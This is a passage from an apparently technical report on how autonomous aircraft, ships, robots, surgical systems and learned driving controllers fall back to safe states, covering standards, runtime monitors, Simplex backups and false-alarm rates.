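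The landing shows that Autoland can land a real aircraft in an emergency. It is weaker evidence that the system can detect an incapacitated pilot, because Autoland responded to a loss of cabin pressure and the pilots were still able to fly. Low pressure is a sensible trigger, since people at that height without extra oxygen may be able to think clearly for only minutes. If a pilot has a stroke in a normally pressurised cabin, there is no pressure loss to detect, so the system must detect the pilot's lack of response or a passenger must press a button.

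Autoland has to keep working for much longer than a car's fallback does. The airport is about 5,700 feet above sea level, so a descent from 23,000 feet at 1,500 feet per minute takes nearly 12 minutes. The engines, controls and navigation all have to keep working for that long. In the terms used for cars, the aircraft has to be fail-operational until it has stopped on the runway.

Autoland can announce its plans, but it also needs controllers to move other aircraft out of the plane's way and keep the runway clear after it lands. This gives the plane roughly the protection that signalling gives a halted train. Recovery was also easy in this case. According to *King Air B200 Lands After Garmin Autoland Activation* (Thurber, 2025), the King Air flew to Oklahoma City the next day at 11,000 feet. A crew depends much less on cabin pressure at that height.

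### One pilot in the cockpit

If a machine can land an aircraft, airlines might question the need for two pilots. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has studied two ways of flying with fewer pilots at the controls. In extended minimum-crew operations, one pilot flies alone during the cruise while the other rests. In single-pilot operations, there is only one pilot for the whole flight.

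The research did not support either. Its report concluded that safety equal to that of a two-pilot crew "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" with current cockpits, according to AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025). This is a weaker finding than showing that one pilot is more dangerous. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots and has an interest in keeping two in the cockpit, welcomed the result.

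EASA will reconsider the cruise proposal only after manufacturers have developed and tested "smart cockpit" systems. According to AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops*, these would have to manage workload, monitor the pilot's health and provide an autonomous safety backup, among other things. Mexico Business News' *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* reports that EASA had already moved its target for a decision from 2027 to 2030.

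If the pilot flying becomes incapacitated, replacing the second pilot with a machine avoids adding risk only if the machine is no more likely than the second pilot to fail to take over. That is a high standard, because the second pilot is qualified, awake and already following the flight, unlike a driver who has been watching a film. As with the takeover experiments, ruling out even a low failure rate would take thousands of consecutive emergencies without a failure. One real success, taken alone, would be compatible with a failure rate as high as 95%. Manufacturers can supply much of the missing evidence through tests and engineering analysis, but these depend on someone having thought of the right emergencies.

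The second pilot also catches a healthy colleague's mistakes, a role that *f* and *g* leave out. Autoland does not detect when a pilot has misread a chart.

Under the cruise proposal, the resting pilot would be a fallback user, with an easier task than most drivers have. An airliner on autopilot can usually fly straight on for several minutes while the resting pilot wakes up and reaches the cockpit, and controllers keep other traffic away. The hard cases are when the pilot at the controls becomes ill without anyone noticing, or when a serious technical failure requires two people at once.

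### Ships and their fallback states

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted a code for autonomous and remotely operated cargo ships in May 2026. The code took effect on 1 July but is not mandatory, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code for the Safety of Maritime Autonomous Surface* (2026). IMO plans to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032, according to Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026).

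The code, printed in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026), distinguishes two terms that road engineers often treat as one. The operational envelope describes what the whole ship can do, while each autonomous system has its own operational design domain. This distinction produces four states.

| State | What has happened | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | The ship and its systems are within their limits | The voyage continues |
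| Degraded | One system has left its own domain, but the ship is still within its envelope | The voyage can continue |
| Fallback | The ship can't stay within its envelope and has entered a state its designers chose beforehand | The ship stays there safely and eventually recovers |
| Unsafe | The ship is outside its envelope and has not reached a fallback state | Staff use a contingency plan |

A ship that loses one of its radars on a clear day might be in a degraded state. If fog then comes down, the remaining sensors may be inadequate, in which case the ship has to enter a fallback state. J3016 can describe both events, but it has no separate term for the first.

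The code's concept of fallback is also broader than J3016's. It covers entering the fallback state, staying in it and recovering from it, so fallback continues after the ship has stopped. The fallback state must not create an "intolerable risk", and depending on the risk assessment, more than one independent fallback state should be available throughout normal operation. Without a common measure of tolerable risk, though, each flag state (the ship's country of registration) will have to decide which risks are intolerable.

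The code's chapter on system design uses "fallback state" for continued operation at reduced performance, but under the definitions a ship still within its envelope would only be degraded. It would help if IMO corrected this inconsistency before the code becomes mandatory, because an operator's staffing and alarms depend on which state the ship is in.

**Drifting and anchoring** are the nearest a ship has to a safe halt, and how safe they are depends on where the ship is. Far out at sea, a drifting ship may be in little danger for a day. A ship five nautical miles from a coast and drifting towards it at 2 knots will reach it in two and a half hours. If the nearest tug is 40 nautical miles away and travels at 12 knots, it will arrive 50 minutes too late. The earlier comparison of options treated the harm per minute as constant, but here it rises as the ship gets closer to the coast.

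An anchor can prevent this only where it can reach the bottom and the seabed is firm enough to hold it. In a storm the ship may drag its anchor, and in a busy channel an anchored ship is an obstacle. An anchor also takes time to stop a ship. In March 2024 the container ship *Dali* lost electrical power as it left Baltimore. Its crew dropped an anchor, but the ship struck the Francis Scott Key Bridge about four minutes after the first blackout, killing six road workers.

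The code calls for ships to be able to drop anchor automatically or by remote command during a fallback or emergency, and for an emergency towing arrangement that works without crew if nobody else can deploy it quickly. It makes neither the standard fallback, which seems right because a ship might be safer holding its position with its engines or continuing slowly to open water. If there is a fire in a compartment that helps to control the ship, the ship must either remain under control or be in a fallback state, so some of the equipment has to be fail-operational.

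A human master is responsible for the ship at all times. The master may be ashore, but must be aboard if anyone else is. Only one master may be responsible at a time, which prevents the kind of confusion that can arise between a driver, a car and a remote assistant. Under the code, crew and remote operators should also always be "able and prepared" to take over, with "ample time" to understand the situation. "Ample time" is as vague as J3016's "several seconds". Someone ashore has plenty of time when a storm is forecast several hours ahead, but not when the ship loses power near a bridge.

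If the connection to shore deteriorates, the ship should enter a fallback state when necessary. After a security incident that cuts communication, it should be able to stay in that state until somebody restores a secure link. That could take days, and the ship would have to stay safe throughout.

The code deals with staffing more directly than any of the road rules. Each ship needs a document that sets minimum staffing, calculated to cover normal operation, fallback states and emergencies. A control centre that operates several ships needs an approved plan for sharing the work, and if a centre approved for one ship takes on a second, the authorities may have to review their assumptions. Any abnormal situation that affects more than one ship should count as an alarm. Under similar rules, a robotaxi company would have had to show before the San Francisco power cut how many cars its staff could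 help at once. However, the code is voluntary, and there is little evidence yet of how strictly authorities will apply it.

### When cutting the power is the wrong stop

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories.

| Category | How the machine stops | Power to the motors afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cutting the power immediately | Off |
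| 1 | A controlled stop, then cutting the power | Off |
| 2 | A controlled stop | On |

An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1. Category 0 relies on the fewest parts, since it can stop the machine without working software. But a fast, heavy arm that loses power may travel further, or along a less predictable path, than one slowed by its motors. Category 2 suits a brief pause, such as when a worker reaches in to remove a part, because the arm can hold its position and resume quickly. However, the worker then depends on the controls to keep the arm still.

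The main safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218. ISO published the current edition of Part 1 in February 2025 (*Robotics. Safety requirements*, 2025). Part 1 treats the robot as an incomplete machine, because the danger depends on what tool the factory attaches and where it puts the arm. An arm that is safe to stop when empty may be unsafe to stop when it is holding a sheet of hot metal in a gripper that needs power to stay closed.

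A halt usually works well for a robot arm on a fixed base. Opening the gate to its work area trips a switch that stops the arm, and the brakes hold it up without power. A worker then checks the area and restarts the arm from outside. A halt is most awkward when the arm has pinned someone, because the locked brakes keep the person trapped until a colleague releases the brakes or moves the arm.

**A walking robot** cannot safely brake and hold its position in mid-step. It needs power to stay upright, because it balances by moving its feet and shifting its weight. Suppose the motors of a 60 kg robot cut out and its joints lock while it is leaning 2 degrees from upright. If all its weight were 1 m above its feet, it would hit the floor after about 1.5 seconds at 4.4 m/s, the speed of an object dropped from 1 m. If its knees gave way instead, it would fall faster.

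People press an emergency stop when a robot is too close to someone, and a category 0 stop could then drop the robot on that person. A category 1 stop is better if the robot has time to crouch, sit or lie down before losing power. But the robot needs working motors, sensors and balance software to lower itself, and a fault in any of these may be the reason for the stop. The learned estimate of whether a robot can still stop, described earlier, would help with part of this problem.

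ISO is writing a separate standard for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power". These may have two legs, four legs or balancing wheels. The standard, ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, was at the committee-draft stage in mid-2026, so national standards bodies were still commenting on it. A second part, on installing such robots in workplaces, is to follow. ISO's parallel draft for other industrial mobile robots leaves out the self-balancing ones. A study group of the engineering association IEEE also treats balance as a central problem. Its report, *A Pathway Study For Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather, 2025), gives more than a quarter of its length to stability, according to the contents list.

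The draft covers only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so a humanoid in a home or a shop is covered by other standards. It also leaves out robots whose speed and direction are entirely under an operator's control. This is a sensible way to divide the work among committees, but a remotely driven robot that loses power poses the same falling hazard.

### A halt with instruments inside a patient

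ISO 10218 doesn't apply to medical robots (ISO, *Robotics*, 2025). Robotically assisted surgical equipment has its own standard, IEC 80601-2-77, published in 2019. *Medical robotics* (Yang, Cambias and colleagues, 2017) proposed the best-known levels of autonomy for these robots.

| Level | What the robot does | What the surgeon does |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | Follows the surgeon's movements | Performs the operation |
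| 1, robot assistance | Guides or limits movements | Keeps continuous control |
| 2, task autonomy | Performs a task, such as a row of stitches | Starts and monitors the task |
| 3, conditional autonomy | Proposes plans and carries one out | Chooses or approves the plan |
| 4, high autonomy | Makes medical decisions | Supervises |
| 5, full autonomy | Performs the whole operation | Nothing |

The levels for surgical robots are numbered like those in J3016, but readers can't tell from the number who performs the fallback. A Level 4 car has to perform it without help from anyone on board, while a surgeon still supervises a Level 4 surgical robot. A hospital manager who knows the car levels could therefore expect too much of the robot. Most surgical robots in use are at the bottom of the scale, so a surgeon is already controlling the instruments when something goes wrong.

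Freezing a surgical robot's instruments can be a good first response, since it prevents a faulty arm from cutting anything else. But breathing or a heartbeat can still push tissue against a rigid blade, and a clamp left closed may cut off the blood supply. If a vessel is bleeding at 100 ml a minute, the patient loses half a litre during a five-minute delay, about a tenth of an adult's blood. Switching the robot off is no better if its grippers have to open before anyone can withdraw them.

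The best way for a surgical robot to halt depends on the stage of the operation. A robot shaping bone can usually stop and lift its cutter away, but one holding an artery closed may need to keep holding it until a person clamps it. The staff beside the table then release the instruments by hand, take them out, and finish the operation with ordinary tools if the robot can't continue.

Surgical robots have the fastest human fallback of these machines, because trained people are within arm's reach and already attending to the patient. That fallback gets weaker as the surgeon does less. Bainbridge's argument about lost practice applies to a surgeon who supervises hundreds of automated operations and then has to finish one by hand. Remote surgery also depends on a communication link that can fail, so someone beside the patient still needs to be able to operate.

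### Testing the transfer

The table applies the five conditions for a safe halt to the main fallback of each machine. The entries are judgments about typical designs, so a particular model may do better or worse.

| Machine and fallback | Notices the problem | Has a safe place or position | Has protection there | Recovers quickly | Copes when many need help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone that returns or lands | Yes for a lost link, less surely for wind or obstacles | Only if it can reach a clear site | At a controlled site | Slowly if it lands elsewhere | Poorly if a shared network fails |
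| Aircraft that lands itself | Yes for low cabin pressure, less surely for illness | A suitable runway, minutes away | Yes, from controllers | Yes, at an airport | Rarely an issue |
| Ship that drifts, anchors or holds position | Systems should detect their own limits | Depends on depth, weather and coast | Partly, if other ships keep clear | Often takes hours | Depends on staff and tugs |
| Fixed industrial arm that stops | Yes for an open gate | Usually where it is | Yes, from its fence | Yes, if staff are nearby | Usually costs only production |
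| Walking robot that crouches | Perhaps too late | Only after a controlled movement | Where staff keep people away | Usually, in a workplace | Poorly if a software fault is common to all |
| Surgical robot that freezes | The surgeon often does | Depends on the stage of surgery | From the team at the table | Within minutes, if they have practised | Needs a team for each patient |

Only the fixed robot arm does well in nearly every column. Its operating conditions are also the most like a metro's, because a fence keeps people out, trained staff are nearby, and standing still does little harm.

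J3016's question of who performs the fallback is the part that transfers most easily. It must be settled for every machine here before work starts, including what happens if the first person or system to receive the job doesn't respond. The standard's definition of the minimal risk condition transfers badly, because a "stable, stopped condition" describes an aircraft only after the fallback has succeeded, and a drifting ship may be neither stable nor stopped. The code for ships offers a better general definition, in which designers choose a state beforehand, show that its risk is tolerable and plan the recovery.

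The railway method of assigning each function separately also transfers well. On a ship, software can steer while a person deals with a fire, and in an operating theatre a robot can hold an instrument while the surgeon controls the bleeding. Railways' caution about restarting is useful for other machines too. A factory worker checks the cell before restarting a robot arm for much the same reason that a British controller records why an unattended train stopped.

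Other parts of the railway scheme, such as halting on weak evidence and leaving obstacle detection to the system, work only in protected surroundings. Air traffic control gives a self-landing aircraft some of this protection, and a landing site with controlled access does the same for a drone. A delivery drone over a street and a humanoid in a kitchen lack such protection, so their designers can't assume that stopping early is the cautious choice. The humanoid may have to stay powered and balanced beside the person it might hurt until it can lower itself somewhere else.

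## Learned controllers whose envelope is hard to specify

J3016 and IEC 62290 presuppose that someone can write down the conditions a machine is meant to handle. This is harder for a learned controller, which gets its behaviour from examples instead of rules engineers wrote. Its makers know which examples they used but may be unable to list the conditions in which it will work. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* that engineers usually choose a learned model because nobody can fully specify those conditions.

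An end-to-end driving model turns camera images directly into a path for the car, without separate hand-written programs for recognising objects and planning a way around them. A vision-language-action (VLA) model similarly turns camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot's arm.

Even a carefully written envelope may not match the training examples. Dario and colleagues studied a model that finds the runway in pictures from a landing aircraft. Their envelope included clear daylight, a fully visible runway, and limits on the aircraft's position and angle. They found that about 36% of the 12,212 images in a public training set fell outside the position and angle limits.

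*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives an example of the opposite mismatch, in which a rare traffic sign is inside a car's operational design domain (ODD) but appears in too few training images for the model to learn it. The car could misread the sign without leaving its ODD, so checking whether the car is inside its ODD would not reveal the problem.

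### How learned controllers fail in unfamiliar conditions

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-MOR*, tested seven VLA models on 40 simulated tasks, then repeated the tasks with 22 kinds of disturbance, such as a blurred camera image, delayed commands or irrelevant text in the instruction. The models succeeded in 79–97% of undisturbed attempts but only 40–63% of disturbed ones.

The models also failed in different ways, so an engineer who had thoroughly tested one could not have written a reliable envelope for another. UniVLA kept 58–65% of its normal success rate when the picture was noisy, too bright or shaking, but only 2% with motion blur. TBD-VLA kept about 68% at every strength of motion blur. Even the mildest level of irrelevant text in the instruction stopped two models almost completely, while the other five kept 60–73% of their normal success rate.

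Ordinary test scores don't reveal these limits either. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2026) compared six released robot models in simulation and found that their scores on standard tasks were within 1.58 percentage points of one another. When the researchers changed the camera position, the robot, the lighting and other conditions, the gap grew to 14.62 points. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) had already found that performance fell most when the camera's viewpoint or the robot's starting position changed, and less when the lighting or background did.

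*Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) tested six published models on rare scenes without first training them on such scenes. It concludes that models that reason about the scene perform better. The best of these, Alpamayo 1.5, had an average path error of 3.30, against 10.04 for the best conventional end-to-end model. But AutoVLA, which also reasons, had the largest error of the six, 22.12. Most of the models had average manoeuvre scores in a range that the paper associates with driving at the wrong speed or not following an instruction.

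### Ways to notice an exit

A monitor is software that watches a controller and raises an alarm when something seems wrong. Dario and colleagues built three kinds for their runway model.

A rule check compares measurements such as position, speed and weather with written limits. Engineers can verify such a rule, but it works only for things the machine can measure. The envelope required a clear day, but the runway data didn't include the weather, so the monitor couldn't check this condition. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (2026) proposes using a vision-language model to recognise ODD conditions from camera images. This would fill some of the gaps, but the rule check would then depend on another learned model.

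The statistical check looked for pictures unlike the training data. It measured each picture's brightness, colour saturation, amount of detail and number of edges, and rejected pictures with extreme values. The third monitor rejected detections when the runway model's internal values were outside the range for correct detections.

The researchers tested all three on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were new to the model. Without a monitor, the model was wrong on about 20% of the images. The percentages below follow from their results.

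| Monitor | Share of errors caught | Share of correct results rejected | Share of alarms that were real errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule check | 23% | 20% | 22% |
| Statistical check | 20% | 19% | 21% |
| Internal check | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| All three together | 48% | 39% | 24% |

A monitor that rejected images at random would have been correct about 20% of the time, so the rule check and the statistical check were hardly better than chance at picking out errors. This is only partly a fault, because they look for unsuitable conditions, which the model often handles. But it means an unfamiliar input is only weak evidence of a mistake.

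The statistical check was more useful but erratic on images the researchers had deliberately damaged. It rejected every picture with moderate defocus blur, including the 58% that the model had handled correctly. On pictures blurred as if seen through frosted glass, at the same severity, it caught only about 16% of the model's errors. Dario and colleagues concluded that their monitors rejected too many good results to be used in safety-critical systems.

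Another method is to run several models and raise an alarm when they disagree. This works only if they make different mistakes. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) warns that learned components often share faults, and two models trained on similar pictures may well miss the same unusual vehicle. Combining different kinds of evidence can help. *VLA-FAIL* (2026), which detects failures in real and simulated robot tasks, combines a signal that tends to come early with a more accurate one, and only the combination was reliable across tasks.

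### Handing control to a simpler controller

These monitors mostly try to predict when a learned model will go wrong. The Simplex architecture avoids much of the need for such predictions by using a backup whose limits engineers can calculate. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance learned controller that normally runs the machine but doesn't have to be trusted, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. The monitor switches to the safe controller when it detects danger, and switches back when it judges this to be safe.

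The monitor has to switch to the safe controller while that controller can still recover the machine. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) and its safe controller brakes at 4 m/s². The car needs 50 m to stop, so the monitor must switch before the clear road ahead shrinks to 50 m. Engineers can work out this switching point without knowing what the learned controller would have done.

However, the monitor may switch too early. If the engineers can prove only that the car will brake at 3 m/s², the braking distance rises to about 67 m, and the learned controller loses 17 m of road that it might have used safely. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, reduce this loss by calculating the safe region for current conditions while the machine is running. Their system stayed safe when they introduced faults and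 when a controller trained to imitate examples was in control.

Nesti and colleagues tested Simplex on a balancing pendulum and a small rover, and reported that its backup controller prevented faults from the learned component. They could calculate the pendulum's recoverable region, but for the rover they used limits on speed and distance from obstacles, because equations that cover every unsafe situation are difficult to write.

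A car on a public road is harder still, because the monitor needs data on how much road is clear, which usually comes from learned software too. A monitor that checks only for clear road would also let a car drive into an empty closed lane. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that most such designs guard against immediate dangers such as collisions. It proposes also checking whether a command would take the car into a restricted area or make the trip impossible to complete. Because the safe controller often just stops the machine, Simplex still depends on a halted machine being safe.

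Something like Simplex has reached commercial cars. NVIDIA says its DRIVE AV software pairs an end-to-end model with a safety-certified system for perception and planning, and it has announced a similar arrangement for the Mercedes-Benz CLA. The company's description doesn't show how well the pairing works. But some backup of this kind seems necessary while, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) says, complete verification of realistic learned systems "remains out of reach".

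### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a monitor makes a million checks, and the machine is outside its envelope in 100 of them. The monitor detects 95% of these cases and raises a false alarm in 1% of the other checks.

| | Checks | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Machine outside its envelope | 100 | 95 |
| Machine inside its envelope | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,094 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms are real, or about 1 in 106. The monitor is quite accurate, but exits are so rare that even a small error rate on the other checks produces far more false alarms than real ones. For half the alarms to be real, the monitor could raise a false alarm on only about 1 in 10,500 checks.

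At one check per second, this monitor raises 36 false alarms an hour. A car that halted for each one would stop every 100 seconds on average. If a remote assistant instead spent one minute on each alarm, the 70 assistants in the earlier example could handle the alarms from only about 117 of their 2,500 cars.

The monitor raises about 105 false alarms for every envelope exit it catches, so it is still worth using if catching an exit prevents more than about 105 times the harm of an unnecessary halt. This could easily be true on a fenced metro, where a halt does little harm, but is less likely in a motorway lane.

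Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, measured this trade-off for simulated robots that could stop a failing attempt and start again. Such a monitor is worth using only if its false-alarm rate is below

*p*/(1 − *p*) × *s*/*k*,

where *p* is the share of attempts that fail, *s* is the average amount the monitor saves per failed attempt, and *k* is the cost of a false alarm. In one test, *p* was 0.137. Measured in the cost of one restart, the researchers' figures give an *s* of about 0.079 and a *k* of about 1.24, so the limit was about 1%. They had tuned the monitor to give 5% false alarms, but on new attempts it gave 7.25%, so the robot would have done better without it.

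Even a detector that caught every failure immediately would show a saving only if its false-alarm rate stayed within a limit of 2.0–3.3%. Another kind of monitor, also tuned to a 5% false-alarm rate, had an actual rate of 26.5%. A third sampled one model's planned action eight times and looked for disagreement. Its false-alarm rate was only 2.3%, but it still didn't show a saving.

These results depend on costs that the researchers chose. Every failed attempt ended because the robot ran out of time, so the monitor could save only time. A monitor that prevented injuries would have a much larger *s*. But a designer of any machine should worry that a monitor tuned to one false-alarm rate may have a much higher rate in use. When the robot responded to an alarm with a scripted recovery, pausing, sometimes letting go of the object, and backing away before continuing, the extra cost fell by a factor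 of 3 to 13.

A person who has dismissed a hundred false alarms will reasonably expect the next to be false too. If they dismiss half the real alarms, the monitor and the person together catch only 47.5% of exits instead of 95%. The operator in Tempe made a different mistake, relying too much on automation that usually worked.

### Why repeated checks help less than expected

One remedy is to wait for three alarms in a row. If the checks were independent, this would cut the false-alarm rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million. The monitor would still catch about 86% of exits (0.95³), and almost 99% of its alarms would be real.

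But successive pictures from a camera are nearly identical. If low sun causes a false alarm in one picture, it will probably cause another in the next. Suppose each false alarm has a 90% chance of being followed by another. Three false alarms in a row then happen in 0.81% of checks (0.01 × 0.9 × 0.9), so only about 1% of the alarms are real, which is hardly better than before.

Missed exits from the operating envelope also repeat. If each check misses 5% of exits, three independent checks would all miss the same exit only once in 8,000 times (0.05³). But if the monitor misses an obstacle because the training data contained nothing like it, it may miss that obstacle in every picture until the car hits it.

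The same repetition makes false alarms come in runs, which average ten alarms each in this example. The 36 false alarms an hour would then cause only three or four separate halts, but that is still about twice as many requests as the 70 assistants could handle.

Test results can mislead for the same reason, because even a million pictures taken on one sunny afternoon are not independent tests. Dario and colleagues therefore avoided splitting pictures of the same runway between their training and validation data. Waiting for more evidence also delays detection, and *Progress Probes* (2026) evaluates a monitor by both its false alarms and how early it detects a failure.

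### A halt in a safe state

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people overseeing a system must be able to disregard or reverse its output, interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar control that brings it "to a halt in a safe state", and stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much.

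This stop function is stricter than J3016's "stable, stopped condition" because it requires the halted state to be safe. But it assumes a safe state exists, and a walking robot, for example, has to crouch to reach one. The stop function also depends on a person noticing the problem, so it doesn't help if that person has learned to ignore the alarms.

These duties don't apply yet. An amending law in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of what people use them for, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety laws. Article 14 does not apply directly to cars, which the Act leaves to vehicle-approval law, but the Commission must take the article's requirements into account when it writes vehicle rules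 on AI.

The UN vehicle forum is at an earlier stage. According to the proposal to set up its AI group, manufacturers were presenting vehicles in which AI performs safety-critical functions, but approval authorities had no frame of reference for auditing how manufacturers developed them (GlobalAutoRegs, *AI*). The forum adopted the group's terms of reference in June 2025, and in September its automated-driving working party received a proposal for guidance on assessing training data (GlobalAutoRegs, *Artificial intelligence in vehicles*, 2025).

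The group has since collected definitions, examples of AI in vehicles, and literature that includes J3016. GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial Intelligence informal group status report to GRVA* records that in January 2026 Canada's representative urged experts "not to consider regulation mature enough". By June the group had not finished its main product, a reference document with guiding questions and answers, and asked for another year. It now plans to submit the document to the forum in June 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The questions could help an authority examine a manufacturer's methods, but they wouldn't by themselves limit how many exits a car may miss.

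### Narrower envelopes or more capable controllers

One way to handle learned controllers is to narrow the envelope until engineers can specify it. The best evidence for this approach is that some of the largest drops in success rate in the robot tests came from conditions an operator can control. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the model π0.5 succeeded in 97% of attempts when the lighting changed but only 71% when the camera moved. A factory can avoid this drop by bolting the camera in place, without knowing why the model is so sensitive to camera position.

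Engineers may not have to list every operating condition by hand. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) proposes deriving the envelope from data as a bounded region that software can check. The region would show where the makers have evidence, but it would miss any condition not recorded in the data.

Narrowing the operating envelope is less effective on public roads. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) points out that nobody can list every conceivable driving situation. A manufacturer can exclude snow or freeways, but it can't exclude every street where something unlisted might happen, because that would rule out all of them.

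The alternative is to make controllers so capable that a written envelope matters less. J3016 already defines Level 5 in roughly this way, by what a typically skilled driver could manage. Developers can remove particular weaknesses, and the evidence for this is good. In simulation, new camera positions lowered π0.5's success rate by 16 percentage points, but they lowered the rate of *VersaCamVLA* (2026), a model built to cope with them, by only 0.81 points. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) describes a training method that raised a real robot's success with unfamiliar camera positions from 5 to 14 out of 30 on a task with a headphone stand. With a laptop lid, the robot succeeded all 30 times.

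The strongest evidence outside the laboratory is Waymo's low overall crash rate, since its cars rely heavily on learned software and must constantly meet situations that nobody listed. But the cars achieved that rate within a written envelope. In the robot studies, the researchers already knew that camera position was a problem, but they might not have thought to test whether irrelevant text in an instruction would make a model almost stop working. A more convincing result would be a controller that kept its performance under changes its makers had neither trained it for nor expected.

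More capable controllers also make monitoring harder. If real problems fell from 1 in 10,000 checks to 1 in 100,000, the same monitor would raise more than 1,000 false alarms for every real one. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues found some evidence of this. One of their monitors reduced costs in some tests on deliberately weakened robots, most of all where 34% of attempts failed. But no monitor clearly reduced costs on the stronger robots, which failed 11–14% of the time. Bainbridge's irony about human operators therefore seems to apply to software monitors too.

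For now, the evidence for narrowing is stronger wherever the operator controls the surroundings, as in a factory or on a fenced railway. On public roads, manufacturers need both narrowing and a competent controller. They can exclude conditions that a simple rule can detect, such as a freeway closure already on the map, but the car has to handle closures that nobody has reported. Even with a very capable main controller, the simpler backup would need a written envelope, because engineers have to know when it can bring the machine to safety.
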